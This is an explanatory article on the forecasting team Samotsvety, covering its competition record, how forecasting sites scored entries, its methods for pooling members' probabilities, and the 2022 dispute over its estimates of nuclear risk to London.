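# Samotsvety Forecasting and its estimates of nuclear and AI risk

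## The team and its competition record

Samotsvety Forecasting is a small group that estimates the probabilities of future events and publishes some of its estimates. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it as a three-person team on CSET-Foretell, a site where the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University asked the public to forecast technology and international security. They won the site's first two seasons, 2020 and 2021, and invited others to join. In 2022 the larger group published estimates of the chances of a nuclear strike on London and of AI systems taking power from humanity. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* lists coverage of the nuclear estimates by WIRED, CNN and El País.

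Nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear or AI catastrophes. Readers who trust Samotsvety's estimates do so mostly because the team did well on other questions, so it matters exactly what the team won and how the competition site scored forecasts.

### Members and founders

According to Lifland's *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* (2022), the founders looked for people with strong accuracy records and sensible comments, mostly on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, with a few from Foretell and from Metaculus, another such site. Some members joined through social connections, which Lifland noted tilted the group toward effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

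Samotsvety's track record page lists sixteen people. Eight are superforecasters, whom the company Good Judgment has certified as among its most accurate forecasters. None of the three founders is listed as one. Juan Cambeiro, an epidemiology student, came first in a Covid forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Jared Leibowich, a data scientist, came first out of 7,000 in a Good Judgment contest on the news of 2021.

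The founders have since worked on other projects. Yagudin runs Arb Research, a consultancy. Sempere founded Sentinel, which monitors the news for early signs of global catastrophes and tries to prevent them. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. He co-wrote its *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years.

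Samotsvety's members now publish together less often. The group put out three sets of risk forecasts in 2022, then a short update on AI and a post-mortem of a failed Supreme Court prediction in early 2023. In the newest entry on its list of publications, dated 22 October 2024, seven members estimate how likely various catastrophes are to kill more than a million people in a single year of the following decade. The team still invites consulting requests on its home page, so its members seem more likely to be busy elsewhere than to have disbanded.

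### How the site kept score

A forecaster on these sites enters a probability and can revise it until the question resolves. No single probability other than 0% or 100% can be proved wrong, so skill can be judged only over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Suppose someone gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to another that does not. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the Brier score is 0.065. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows.

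A second version of the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. Honner (2023), in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*, gives the example of a 70% forecast of rain before a dry day, which scores 0.98 under this version and 0.49 under the simpler one. Good Judgment Open appears to use the doubled scale. In a forum discussion of these sites, Sempere gave the score for a 3% forecast of something that did not happen as 0.0018, which is twice 0.03 squared. A 50% forecast always scores 0.5 on that scale.

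Comparing two people's Brier scores tells you little unless they answered the same questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example relevant to rare disasters, with fifty questions about events that have a 50% chance and fifty about events that have a 5% chance. One forecaster is perfect on the rare events but no better than chance on the others, and averages about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but does fairly well on the others, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better, lower score because getting rare events right hardly changes the average.

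CSET-Foretell scored forecasters relative to each other to account for differences between questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, define this relative Brier score as the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the crowd's combined forecast on the same question, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, the company behind the platform, explained that skipping a question neither helps nor hurts a forecaster's score, and that points build up daily, so an early correct forecast earns more than a late one.

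The leaderboard then added these numbers up. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), written after Foretell had moved to the University of Maryland and been renamed INFER, calls the total a cumulative accuracy score, and Sempere and Lawsen also describe Foretell as rewarding the sum. The total therefore depends on both accuracy and the number of questions answered. Someone who beats the crowd by 0.10 on each of five questions gets −0.5, while someone who beats it by only 0.03 on each of forty questions gets −1.2 and ranks far higher.

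Sempere and Lawsen went further and argued that forecasters could gain an advantage by answering questions they knew nothing about. Suppose two rivals give 20% and 60%, and a third person enters their average, 40%. If the event happens, the rivals score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the copier scores 0.36 (lower is better). If it does not happen, the copier is again ahead by 0.04. Roesch held that copying the crowd gains nothing. The answer depends on the benchmark, because the copier beats the average of other people's scores but only matches the score of their averaged forecast.

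The same paper contains a more serious complaint, which is that the rule sometimes rewards a false probability. The site weighted each forecast by the share of a question's life that it covered, and a question that resolved early had a short life. Imagine an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks; otherwise the question runs for a full year and resolves "no". An entry of p for those two weeks, followed by 0%, has an expected score of

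0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

and this is lowest at p ≈ 0.74. The honest answer was 10%. Sempere and Lawsen's example of a forecaster playing for points was none other than Yagudin, Sempere's own teammate. Under a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025, Yagudin had written: "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points." A "no" could only come years later, he added, when he would probably no longer care.

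Every competitor faced the same rules, and the distortion mainly affects questions that can end early. It seems unlikely to have produced margins as wide as Samotsvety's, but it is a reason not to treat the leaderboard as a pure measure of accuracy.

### The results

Samotsvety first published its totals on its own site, and the September 2022 version of the record differs from the current one. The 2021 figures kept changing, presumably because some questions from that season did not resolve until 2023.

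| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | – |
| 2021, as of September 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | +0.064 |
| 2021, current figures | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

These were clear wins in two consecutive seasons, and Lifland (2022) estimates in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* that the second season's field included about fifty professional forecasters. Molly Hickman, now a member of the team, finished eighth in 2020 with −0.529. By the team's account, the founders finished fifth, sixth and seventh, so their three scores would sum to −1.587 or better. The team's official score of −0.912 is smaller in magnitude, which suggests that it was closer to an average of the members' scores than a sum, and that the team did not win simply by having more members.

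Dividing the team's score by a rival's makes little sense as a measure of how much better it was, because scores are relative to the crowd's and totals grow with every question answered. Yet in 2022 the team captioned its leaderboard "a bit more than twice as good as the next best team". The same calculation would make Samotsvety fifteen times as good as its nearest rival in 2020 and, on current figures, almost four times as good in 2021. Scott Alexander repeated a version of the caption on his widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, where he called the margin "absolutely obscene". He concluded that on the question of whom to trust, "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'", a quotation that now appears on the team's home page. He also described the team as some of the world's best superforecasters, although the three who won the competition are not on record as holding that title.

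Lifland's profile at the RAND Forecasting Initiative, as INFER is now called, shows more clearly where his edge came from. His relative scores on the twenty most recently resolved questions average about −0.07, which is good by Sempere and Lawsen's benchmark of −0.05 or below. He beat the crowd on thirteen questions and lost to it on seven. Five questions account for over nine-tenths of the total, and two of them were about whether particular politicians would sit on China's top leadership committee at the end of 2022, so they were hardly independent. The edge is real, but a few different outcomes would have changed it a good deal.

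Every member with a published score on Good Judgment Open also has a lower, and so better, Brier score than the median for other forecasters on the same questions, generally by a fifth to a third. Yagudin has 0.185 against a median of 0.275. Jonathan Mann, who works in finance, has 0.156 against 0.246, and Lifland has 0.23 against 0.301. These results are less surprising given that the founders recruited people partly for their records on the site. Lifland also called his own gap "a bit inflated", because he sometimes picked questions after other forecasters tipped him off that the crowd was badly wrong.

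He has also disclosed weaker results. In a 2022 contest about AI progress on the forecasting site Hypermind, he came 70th of 146 after missing badly on two questions that the crowd also missed.

Before February 2022, the team bet on the prediction market Insight Prediction that Russia would invade Ukraine. That single large wager was enough to put the team fourth on the site's leaderboard. The team fairly presents the bet as an example of backing its forecasts with money, but one correct call is limited evidence of skill.

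The team compiled all of this itself, and some details conflict. For 2020, the summary places the founders fifth, sixth and seventh, while Lifland's own entry places him first that season. For 2021, the summary lists four individual places (first, second, fourth and fifth) for a team of three, and Yagudin's entry places him third. Some of these discrepancies are probably due to outdated figures, since the leaderboards kept changing and members updated their entries at different times. The team victories are not in doubt, but the individual rankings are unreliable.

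### Is the team better than superforecasters?

When Lifland published the group's AI forecasts in September 2022, he ranked the sources he would defer to on AI risk and placed Samotsvety's combined forecast above one from superforecasters. He conceded that he was biased. When a reader asked whether the ranking was specific to AI, he said it applied to forecasting generally, though probably to AI most of all.

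His main evidence came from INFER, where the three founders held three of the top four places. At least a few superforecasters had taken part, and none had finished above them. He also cited particular misses by superforecasters. Shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, they put the chance of no invasion at 84%, while he had said 55%. During the Delta wave of Covid, they gave a 14% chance that average daily US cases would rise above 140,000 and a 2% chance that they would pass 210,000. Cases peaked at about 150,000.

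The Covid example is weak evidence by itself, as Lifland said. Events with a 14% chance happen one time in seven, and cases never came near 210,000, though Lifland still thought 2% was far too low. Another forecaster replied that the question had looked extremely easy at the time, so it might not show how superforecasters usually perform, and that anyone looking for mistakes by an elite group will find some. A fair test would fix the list of questions in advance. Lifland agreed but said that a bad answer to an easy question still counts against the people who gave it, and the critic accepted this. A superforecaster in the discussion offered an explanation that both sides could accept, which was that superforecasters do not always try very hard because nobody rewards them for researching every question deeply.

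INFER is the only serious evidence left, and it is inconclusive. It compares three people with whichever superforecasters took part, on a leaderboard that rewards making more forecasts. Lifland's claim was about combined forecasts, and those of superforecasters draw on many more people. The two groups also overlap, since half of Samotsvety's members are certified superforecasters. The record supports only the claim that the founders were at least as good as strong individual superforecasters on Foretell's questions.

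Lifland said he would be excited to see a tournament between Samotsvety, superforecasters and any other team that wanted to enter. The team's record includes no such contest, and no later head-to-head comparison is known. A single tournament might not have settled much, because luck affects the results. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from the summer of 2026, Alexander writes that every forecasting competition involves "a heavy dose of luck". Only two of the ten best human forecasters in that spring's Metaculus Cup were in the top ten again partway through the summer edition. Samotsvety's two consecutive first places are therefore better evidence of skill than one win by a spectacular margin would be. Human teams are also no longer the only rivals, since Alexander judges the best AI forecasting systems too close to the best people to tell apart.

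The team cautions that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. Lifland's question list, for example, includes whether Nvidia would complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, how much the US would trade with China in a given year, and whether the World Health Organization would declare a new emergency.

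## How the team combines its members' forecasts

Samotsvety's members often disagreed by a factor of a hundred or more on events as unlikely as a nuclear strike on London, so the team's published estimates depended on how it combined their forecasts as well as on each member's skill.

### Discussing and splitting the question

The team starts by discussing the questions. An INFER article that Samotsvety excerpts on its site describes the three founders meeting regularly to look at questions from different angles, and mentions research in which teams that debated their forecasts beat individuals working alone. For its AI forecasts, the group spent several weekly meetings going through one long report on AI risk, though Samotsvety (2023) says that members short of time may only have skimmed it. The team made its nuclear forecasts faster, collecting numbers from eight people within five days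 in March 2022. Three of the eight were outsiders with good forecasting records.

Next, the team uses decomposition, which means splitting an event into steps, estimating the probability of each step given the one before, and multiplying the probabilities. In March, Samotsvety (2022) estimated the chance that a Londoner would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. It split this into the chance of nuclear warfare between NATO and Russia, of a bomb hitting London if that happened, of the person failing to leave the city in time, and of the person dying if the bomb fell. Some members preferred to split the question further, for example by starting with the chance of any direct fighting between Russia and NATO.

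*Samotsvety nuclear risk update October 2022* (Sempere and Yagudin, 2022) divides its forecast into three steps: Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine within a month of that, and a bomb hits London within a month of the first explosion outside Ukraine.

Many more people can argue about whether Putin would gain anything from using a nuclear weapon on a 1,000-kilometre front line, a point members raised, than can say whether 0.02% is a sensible chance of losing London. The later steps are harder to judge because they assume someone has already broken the nuclear taboo, and one forecaster worried about this. Errors also multiply, so if the estimates for all three steps are too low by a factor of two, the product is too low by a factor of eight.

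### Why the team averages odds

The team combines its members' probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. It turns each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), so that 20% becomes 0.25. It then multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability.

A plain average barely changes when a very low forecast gets even lower. If one person says 1% and another says 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%, and it is still about 0.5% if the second person says 0.0001% instead. The geometric mean falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, which is desirable if the second person has a good reason for the lower number.

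Taking the geometric mean of odds gives consistent forecasts whether the question asks if an event will happen or if it won't. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 20% and 80%. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.25 and 4, is 1, so the pooled forecast is 50% either way. By contrast, the geometric mean of their probabilities is 40% for the event and 40% against it, which add up to only 80%. If shared evidence doubles every member's odds, the pooled odds also double.

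The October question about Russian nuclear use in Ukraine within a month shows the whole calculation. The seven members gave 27%, 4%, 2%, 0.1%, 9%, 8% and 7%. The team dropped the highest and the lowest, 27% and 0.1%, and turned the other five into odds:

(0.0417 × 0.0204 × 0.0989 × 0.0870 × 0.0753)^(1/5) ≈ 0.056

Odds of 0.056 convert to a probability of 5.3% (0.056 divided by 1.056), the published figure. With all seven answers, the geometric mean of odds would have given about 4.0%, and the plain average about 8.2%. The member who answered 27% accounts for almost half of that plain average. The member who answered 0.1% pulls the untrimmed geometric mean down more than the 27% answer pulls it up, because odds of 0.001 are 56 times lower than the trimmed result, while the odds for 27% are less than seven times higher.

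Alex Mennen argues for the plain average of probabilities instead in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Averaging log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so one unreliable source among many can move their average only so far. Log odds have no limit, so one absurd answer can move their average by any amount. A commenter replied with the example of a lottery ticket that nine people give a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and one person gives a 1 in 10 chance. The plain average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Someone else in the discussion agreed that a plain average fails there and suggested something like a trimmed median.

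Others in the discussion cited data from Metaculus, where averages of log odds had beaten averages of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions. This is the best evidence for the team's choice. But Metaculus did not accept forecasts below 1%, as Samotsvety (2022) noted in October, so its data cannot show which average works best for chances like 0.02%.

Mennen's other argument, that decisions depend on probabilities and not on their logarithms, is harder to answer. The same issue came up in the comments on the March forecast, which Sempere had posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lifland put about 25% on the team's estimate being at least ten times too low, including 5% on its being a hundred times too low. A reader pointed out that these possibilities should dominate the estimate, since averaging over them gives 7.75 times the published number (0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 100). Lifland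 agreed that the team should perhaps have reported that kind of average instead of its best guess. He then lowered his two probabilities to about 10% and 0.5%, but thought the published number should still roughly double.

### What trimming does

Dropping the highest and lowest answers guards against the weakness Mennen described. In March, this trimming raised the aggregate from 3.1 to 24 micromorts (a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death). Sempere said the team trimmed partly because one forecaster had given an extremely low chance of a nuclear exchange.

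Sempere was himself an outlier on another step. He gave London a 5% chance of being hit after a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, partly because he thought defences might intercept the missile. A reader who knew more about missile defence replied that London has no such defences, and Sempere raised his estimate to 8–10%. The team's figure did not change, because his answer had been the lowest and the team had already left it out.

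The members with the most extreme forecasts still affect the result, because they determine which forecasts the team keeps. If the member who said 0.1% in October had not taken part, the team would have dropped the 2% forecast instead, and the result would have been 6.7% instead of 5.3%.

With so few forecasters, clerical mistakes matter too. The October post, published on the 3rd, listed every individual forecast, so a reader was able to redo the sums and find that they did not match. Sempere had left out the last forecast in each list, which exaggerated the rise in risk since March. Samotsvety (2022) corrected the figures on the 4th and said it was looking for more forecasters, since the results were so sensitive to each one.

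The method of combining forecasts made little difference in January 2023, when eight members forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined by a demanding version of the Turing test. Their probabilities for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%. The plain average of all eight forecasts was 31%, and the geometric mean of odds was 30%. These two averages are always close when the forecasts are similar and not near 0% or 100%. The members' agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they had discussed the same arguments with each other for months.

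### Multiplying steps or asking directly

In October the team also asked members directly for the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month. The trimmed aggregate of their answers was 0.066%. Multiplying the probabilities for the three steps gave 0.019% (5.3% × 2.5% × 14%), less than a third as much.

Sempere had expected the product to be higher than the direct estimate, because the direct question required everything to happen within October, while the steps allowed a month each and so covered up to three months. The direct question also included ways London could be hit without nuclear use in Ukraine, such as a false alarm, but these cannot explain the gap. Members gave London only a 0.006% chance of being hit in October if Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and adding that to the product brings it to only about 0.025%.

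He regarded a threefold difference as fairly normal for events below 1% and gave more weight to the product. Yagudin had predicted the mismatch, reasoning that people have little sense of such low probabilities unless they break them down. That is a good reason to prefer the product, but decomposition helps only if the probabilities of the steps are large enough to judge. One member put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine within a month at 0.001%, which is no easier to judge than the original question.

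### Dan Keys's consistency checks

Dan Keys, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, put all the October answers into a spreadsheet and found them "pretty all-over-the-place". The highest and lowest answers differed by a factor of more than a hundred in odds on every question except whether Russia would choose a tactical weapon, and by a factor of about a million on the direct London question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* (2022) pointed its readers to the critique.

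Disagreement on that scale might still reflect different views of the world, so Keys also checked whether each person's answers fitted together. With the members lettered in the order of the published lists, the monthly figures were:

| Member | Use in Ukraine | Spreads beyond Ukraine | London hit | Product | Direct answer | Direct ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 15% | 40% | 1.62% | 1% | 0.62 |
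| B | 4% | 9% | 15% | 0.054% | 0.056% | 1.04 |
| C | 2% | 0.13% | 99.85% | 0.0026% | 0.125% | 48 |
| D | 0.1% | 0.001% | 5% | 0.00000005% | 0.000001% | 20 |
| E | 9% | 1% | 2% | 0.0018% | 0.0144% | 8 |
| F | 8% | 30% | 0.2% | 0.0048% | 0.12% | 25 |
| G | 7% | 5% | 50% | 0.175% | 0.1% | 0.57 |
| Team | 5.3% | 2.5% | 14% | 0.019% | 0.066% | 3.4 |

Members C, D, E and F gave direct answers at least eight times higher than their probabilities for the individual steps implied. C and D had also each given an answer whose odds differed from everyone else's by a factor of more than a hundred. The remaining check compared the monthly answers with the yearly ones. E put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading at 1% within a month and 15% within a year, which implies that only one such escalation in fifteen would come in the first month after a nuclear strike. C had a similar ratio of monthly to yearly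 risk on that step, and E and F had low ratios for London. Four of the seven forecasters therefore failed at least two of the three checks, while A, B and G passed them all. Keys concluded that the arithmetic mainly filtered out careless answers, when it was supposed to combine careful ones.

Sempere replied that some of this happened because the team was working quickly, a bit like an emergency response team. He was also less worried than Keys because trimming removes the highest and lowest answers. His point about speed is reasonable, since a forecast for October is of little use in November, but checks like these take minutes once the numbers are in a spreadsheet.

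Trimming did less than he suggested. It removed D's 0.001% and C's 99.85%, but it kept C's 0.13% and E's 1% for the spread of the conflict, and E's 2% for London. As a result, the team's figures for both of those steps and its final 0.019% are lower than the corresponding figures from all three members who passed the checks. The geometric mean of those three members' own products is about 0.25%, roughly thirteen times the team's figure. Keys had conceded that the averaging generally kept the estimate within their range, but this is true only of the direct figure, not of the product.

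That does not make 0.25% the better forecast, because three people are a very small sample and a consistent forecaster can still be far too pessimistic. The team polled a few more forecasters over the following weeks, and their estimates were lower than the original aggregate, though the crisis may have looked less acute by then.

Yagudin defended outliers. He had put 10–20% on a tied election and 20–30% on a Supreme Court case when the crowd was near zero, though he had also been badly wrong when he was the outlier. He found the low month-to-year ratios suspicious but not absurd, since a nuclear strike might shock everyone into negotiating for a while before the danger returned. His point about outliers is fair but hard to reconcile with Sempere's, because a rule that always discards extreme answers will also discard any that reflect real insight.

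Keys proposed asking the people who gave odd answers whether they stood by them and why. Yagudin agreed that the team should have compared the direct and multiplied estimates and discussed the mismatches with the forecasters before publishing.

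## The 2022 nuclear forecasts and the dispute over them

### The March forecast

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, people in the EA movement were debating whether to leave the big cities. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum had spent the week buying supplies and working out when to leave for the countryside. The reader wrote that the hard part was knowing whether the risk was 1%, which would justify leaving at once, or 0.001%, which would be no reason to worry.

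Samotsvety published its answer for London on 10 March. The eight forecasters put the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within a month at 0.067%. If one happened, they gave an 18% chance that a weapon would hit London, a 25% chance that an informed resident would fail to get out first, and a 78% chance that anyone still there would die:

0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% ≈ 0.0024%

That is 24 micromorts, or a 24-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with fifty years (about 438,000 hours) left to live, the expected loss is roughly ten hours. Most people would lose more than that to missed work and hassle if they moved out for a month, so the team advised against it. Individual forecasts ranged from less than a minute of lost life to about two days.

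The 0.067% came from a base rate, adjusted for the crisis. One member started from 0.1% a year and multiplied by ten because of the war, which gives about 0.08% a month. Sempere used Laplace's law of succession, which puts the chance of an event in the next year at 1/(n+2) after n years without one. He counted from 1953, which gives 1/71, or 1.4% a year and 0.12% a month. He then halved the result because he thought the rule usually overestimates.

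A reader objected that a month like this one must be far more dangerous than average, perhaps by a factor of a hundred. Yagudin replied that a reasonable forecaster would have given events in Ukraine at least a 10% chance of going this badly. The average risk already includes such crises, so the risk during one can be at most ten times the average. Otherwise, these crises alone would contribute more than the whole average. The reader accepted this, but the argument only limits how much riskier the month could be than average. Another reply suggested that much of the disagreement was about how risky an ordinary month is.

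### Scoblic's critique

At the end of March, J. Peter Scoblic and Josh Rosenberg posted a long critique on the same forum. Scoblic, who wrote it, is a nuclear policy expert at the think tank New America and had worked on the US Senate's approval of New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian warheads. Rosenberg, who edited it, worked with the research team of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for studying superforecasters.

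Scoblic doubted that anyone could work out a base rate, because nuclear powers have never fought each other with nuclear weapons. He called this close to Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which the odds cannot be calculated from past frequencies. He quoted James Acton, who had studied nuclear weapons for more than fifteen years and said he could not estimate even the order of magnitude of the risk.

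The team answered that Laplace's law at least gives a starting point. In the same discussion, a commenter argued that false alarms alone made figures like 0.1% absurd, and someone replied with a calculation from a list of 16 close calls. Laplace's law puts the chance of a close call at about 24% a year and the chance that one ends in a detonation at about 5.8%, which multiply to 1.4% a year. Sempere had reached the same figure without counting close calls. The results match because each extra close call makes close calls look more common but less likely to end in war, and the two effects almost cancel out. The person who replied thought a tenth of 1.4% was still reasonable because warning systems had improved. That tenfold reduction matters far more than the formula, and it is the kind of judgement Scoblic distrusted.

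Scoblic also disputed the team's reasons for optimism. In 2019 Luisa Rodríguez had averaged estimates from experts and superforecasters to get a 0.38% annual chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange. The team thought this too high for the period since the Cold War, citing "new de-escalation methods" and lessons from close calls. Its example of a new method was the Washington–Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963. Scoblic pointed out that most US–Russian arms control agreements had since collapsed and that both countries were developing low-yield weapons, which some experts consider more tempting to use. He argued that lessons from close calls would help only if Biden and Putin had learnt them. He would have raised Rodríguez's figure to 0.65% even without the invasion.

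Scoblic objected mainly to the 18% estimate for London. It implied that if Russia and NATO exchanged nuclear fire, there was an 82% chance the city would be spared, which he called a highly confident answer to one of the oldest open questions in nuclear strategy. Capitals contain the leaders and command centres that both sides' doctrines treat as targets. Each side also has a reason to fire first if it expects to lose its weapons on the ground. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, had said in 2018 that its annual exercise always ends in global nuclear war. Scoblic thought 50% would be a reasonable estimate for a strike on London, and his own was 65%.

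He expected evacuation to go badly too, with many people trying to leave at once. His forecast started a step earlier than the team's, with a 5% chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Together, these put the chance of nuclear war at 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month.

| Step | Team | Scoblic | Scoblic ÷ team |
|---|---|---|---|
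| Nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| A weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Resident fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Resident dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Micromorts | 24 | 370 | 15 |

Scoblic and the team agreed on the last step after some correspondence. He had first read the question as asking about a single tactical weapon, which he thought would kill about 8% of people in central London. The team explained that the question also covered larger attacks, and he accepted 78%.

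Scoblic also disliked the unit. Ten hours a month is about twenty minutes a day, and he complained that this equated the apocalypse with "taking a brief nap every day". He was 95% sure that policymakers would ignore numbers in such bloodless terms, and he worried that any who did listen might consider 0.067% too small to bother with. Paul Ingram, who had worked on nuclear weapons policy for thirty years, found this convincing. Another commenter thought the criticism missed the purpose of the forecast. It had helped him advise friends and family on when to leave town, a decision that required comparing the danger with the cost of renting somewhere else for a month. Micromorts are well suited to that decision, but they leave out nearly everything a government would have to consider.

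### What the team's reply left unexplained

Yagudin and Sempere replied that two corrections would "bridge the order of magnitude between our forecasts".

The team's first correction was about evacuation. They had in mind unusually alert readers, such as those following a list of triggers for leaving London published by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Scoblic had taken the question to be about escaping after a nuclear war had begun. He conceded that people with such a plan would have a much better chance, but doubted that many would follow it and stay away for months. Replacing his 70% with the team's 25% cuts his total from 370 micromorts to about 130. The team said this put him within the range of its own forecasters, but it is slightly above the highest of their eight estimates, 112.5.

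The second correction was about Rodríguez's average. Using the geometric mean of odds, the team's usual method, lowers her estimate from 0.38% a year to 0.13%, and the team thought this could explain a difference of 1.5 to 3 times. Scoblic granted the point and said it would lower his estimate of nuclear war "a bit". But he had not used her number to calculate his 1.25%, which came from multiplying 5% by 25%. The two sides' estimates of the chance of a nuclear exchange also differed by a factor of only 1.6, so adopting the team's estimate would still leave him at about 85 micromorts, three and a half times the team's figure. Dividing his original figure by the full factor of three would bring it down to about 44, but it would also put his chance of a nuclear exchange below the team's, which would hide his pessimism about London.

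The team's claim therefore fails, and the largest disagreement remains, over the chance of a strike on London (18% against 65%). The team denied that 18% was a confident answer. It listed four possible outcomes: a one-off accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe, and escalation to places like London. It reasoned that someone who knew nothing would give each 25%, and that the last is less likely than that because both sides want to avoid losing London and Moscow. Scoblic asked why there should be four, since anyone could split containment into one battlefield, one region, all of Ukraine and so on, and push the chance of escalation as low as they liked. He was right, but his own 50% has the same weakness, because it comes from counting only two outcomes. Both figures depend on how leaders would behave after the first explosion, which nobody has seen.

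Metaculus also recruited thirteen experienced forecasters that month. Its *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports that their median forecast for a full-scale nuclear exchange between the US and Russia by the end of the year, with each side launching at least 100 warheads, was 0.35%. Such a war would probably include a strike on London. Over the same nine months, the team's March figures imply about a 0.11% chance of a strike on London if the risk stayed constant, and Scoblic's imply about 0.6%. The Metaculus forecasters were therefore about three times as pessimistic as the team, and Scoblic was less than twice as pessimistic as they were. The Metaculus forecasters also thought a nuclear war was most likely to start through an accident or a false alarm. That would give residents little or no warning, so the team's 25% chance that they would fail to get out may be too low.

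At 370 micromorts, staying in London for a month would shorten life expectancy by about 160 hours, nearly a week, and leaving would no longer be obviously foolish. Yet Scoblic did not recommend leaving either. He lived a few blocks from the White House and said he would happily attend a conference in London, because he expected conventional fighting to give warning first. That supports the team on evacuation, since people who can wait for a warning before leaving should have less than a 70% chance of being caught.

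### The October update

By October, Putin had ordered a partial mobilisation and annexed parts of Ukraine. Samotsvety now put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine at 5.3% within a month and 16% within a year. Some forecasters were wary of their usual methods. One said that superforecasters had failed to predict the invasion because they relied too much on certain base rates and underestimated Putin's willingness to take risks. This forecaster did not want to repeat the mistake. Another cited a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open that forecasts should never go below 5% when a decision depends on one person.

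The team put the chance of a strike on London at about 0.02% if each step was allowed a month, up from 0.012% in March, and at 0.36% if each was allowed a year (16% × 9.6% × 23%). It had promised to consider Scoblic's criticisms, but its estimate of the chance that London would be hit once the war had spread was still far below his 65%, at 14% within a month and 23% within a year.

The team guessed that staying in London for one to three months would shorten a person's life by between 2 and 300 hours. Leaving was a closer call than before, but probably still not worth it for most readers. The team's clearest advice was to leave major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Sempere thought the use of such a weapon would raise the risk about tenfold, but the team's own step-by-step estimates imply a nineteenfold increase, to about a 1 in 280 chance that a nuclear weapon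 would hit London. Keys, who had checked the forecasts for consistency, pointed out that a plan to leave also depends on how long the danger lasts, because leaving home for two weeks is very different from leaving for six months.

Sempere was uneasy about how much the numbers had moved. A good forecast already includes the chance that things will get worse, so a forecaster should not expect it to rise or fall on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Sempere suspected that his forecasts lacked this property and proposed that the team give probabilities closer to 50%. Other members replied that the March forecast had covered only March, and that the world might have ended up in one of the worse 10–20% of scenarios.

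The other members seem to have the better case. The increase shrank to less than twofold once the team corrected its aggregation error, and other forecasts had also risen. In March, Metaculus's professional forecasters gave at most a 1% chance of a nuclear detonation in Ukraine by the end of the year, and by October the site's public forecast was 7%.

The October post also misstated Scoblic's estimate. It said he had given a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, and therefore a 3.2% chance of a strike on London. His 5% was for a conventional war within a year. His monthly figure for London was about 0.07%, so the team overstated it by a factor of almost fifty. The mistake made him look like an extreme outlier, when his March figure was less than four times the team's new one and nearly identical to the 0.066% that the team's members gave when asked directly about October.

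### Who used the numbers

Scoblic had made a similar mistake in June. In an opinion article for CNN, Scoblic and Mandel (2022) wrote that "highly regarded forecasters" gave a 0.8% chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon against London before February 2023. As Samotsvety notes on its list of media mentions, 0.8% was the team's annualised chance of any nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. The team put the chance for London at 18% of that, or about 0.14% a year, so the figure in CNN was more than five times too high. By coincidence, Scoblic's own March steps also give 0.8% for London (5% × 25% × 65%).

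Scoblic and his co-author, the psychologist David Mandel, made their own estimate of a 2.4% chance of a strike on NATO cities. They kept the 5% chance of conventional war but assumed a 95% chance that Russia would then use tactical nuclear weapons and a 50% chance that the war would spread to cities. In March, Scoblic had put the chance of a conventional war turning nuclear at 25%. The two questions differed slightly, and Scoblic and Mandel described 95% as nearly the worst case, but the change shows how much estimates made by multiplying probabilities depend on steps that nobody can check.

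El País, by contrast, correctly described the March estimate as 24 chances in a million for an "alert citizen" of London, keeping the condition that the person was paying attention. WIRED covered the group at length in an article about micromorts and reported Sempere's estimate that the risk over the next one to three months might now be around 40 micromorts. Combining the October chance of a strike with the March figures for evacuation and death gives a similar number.

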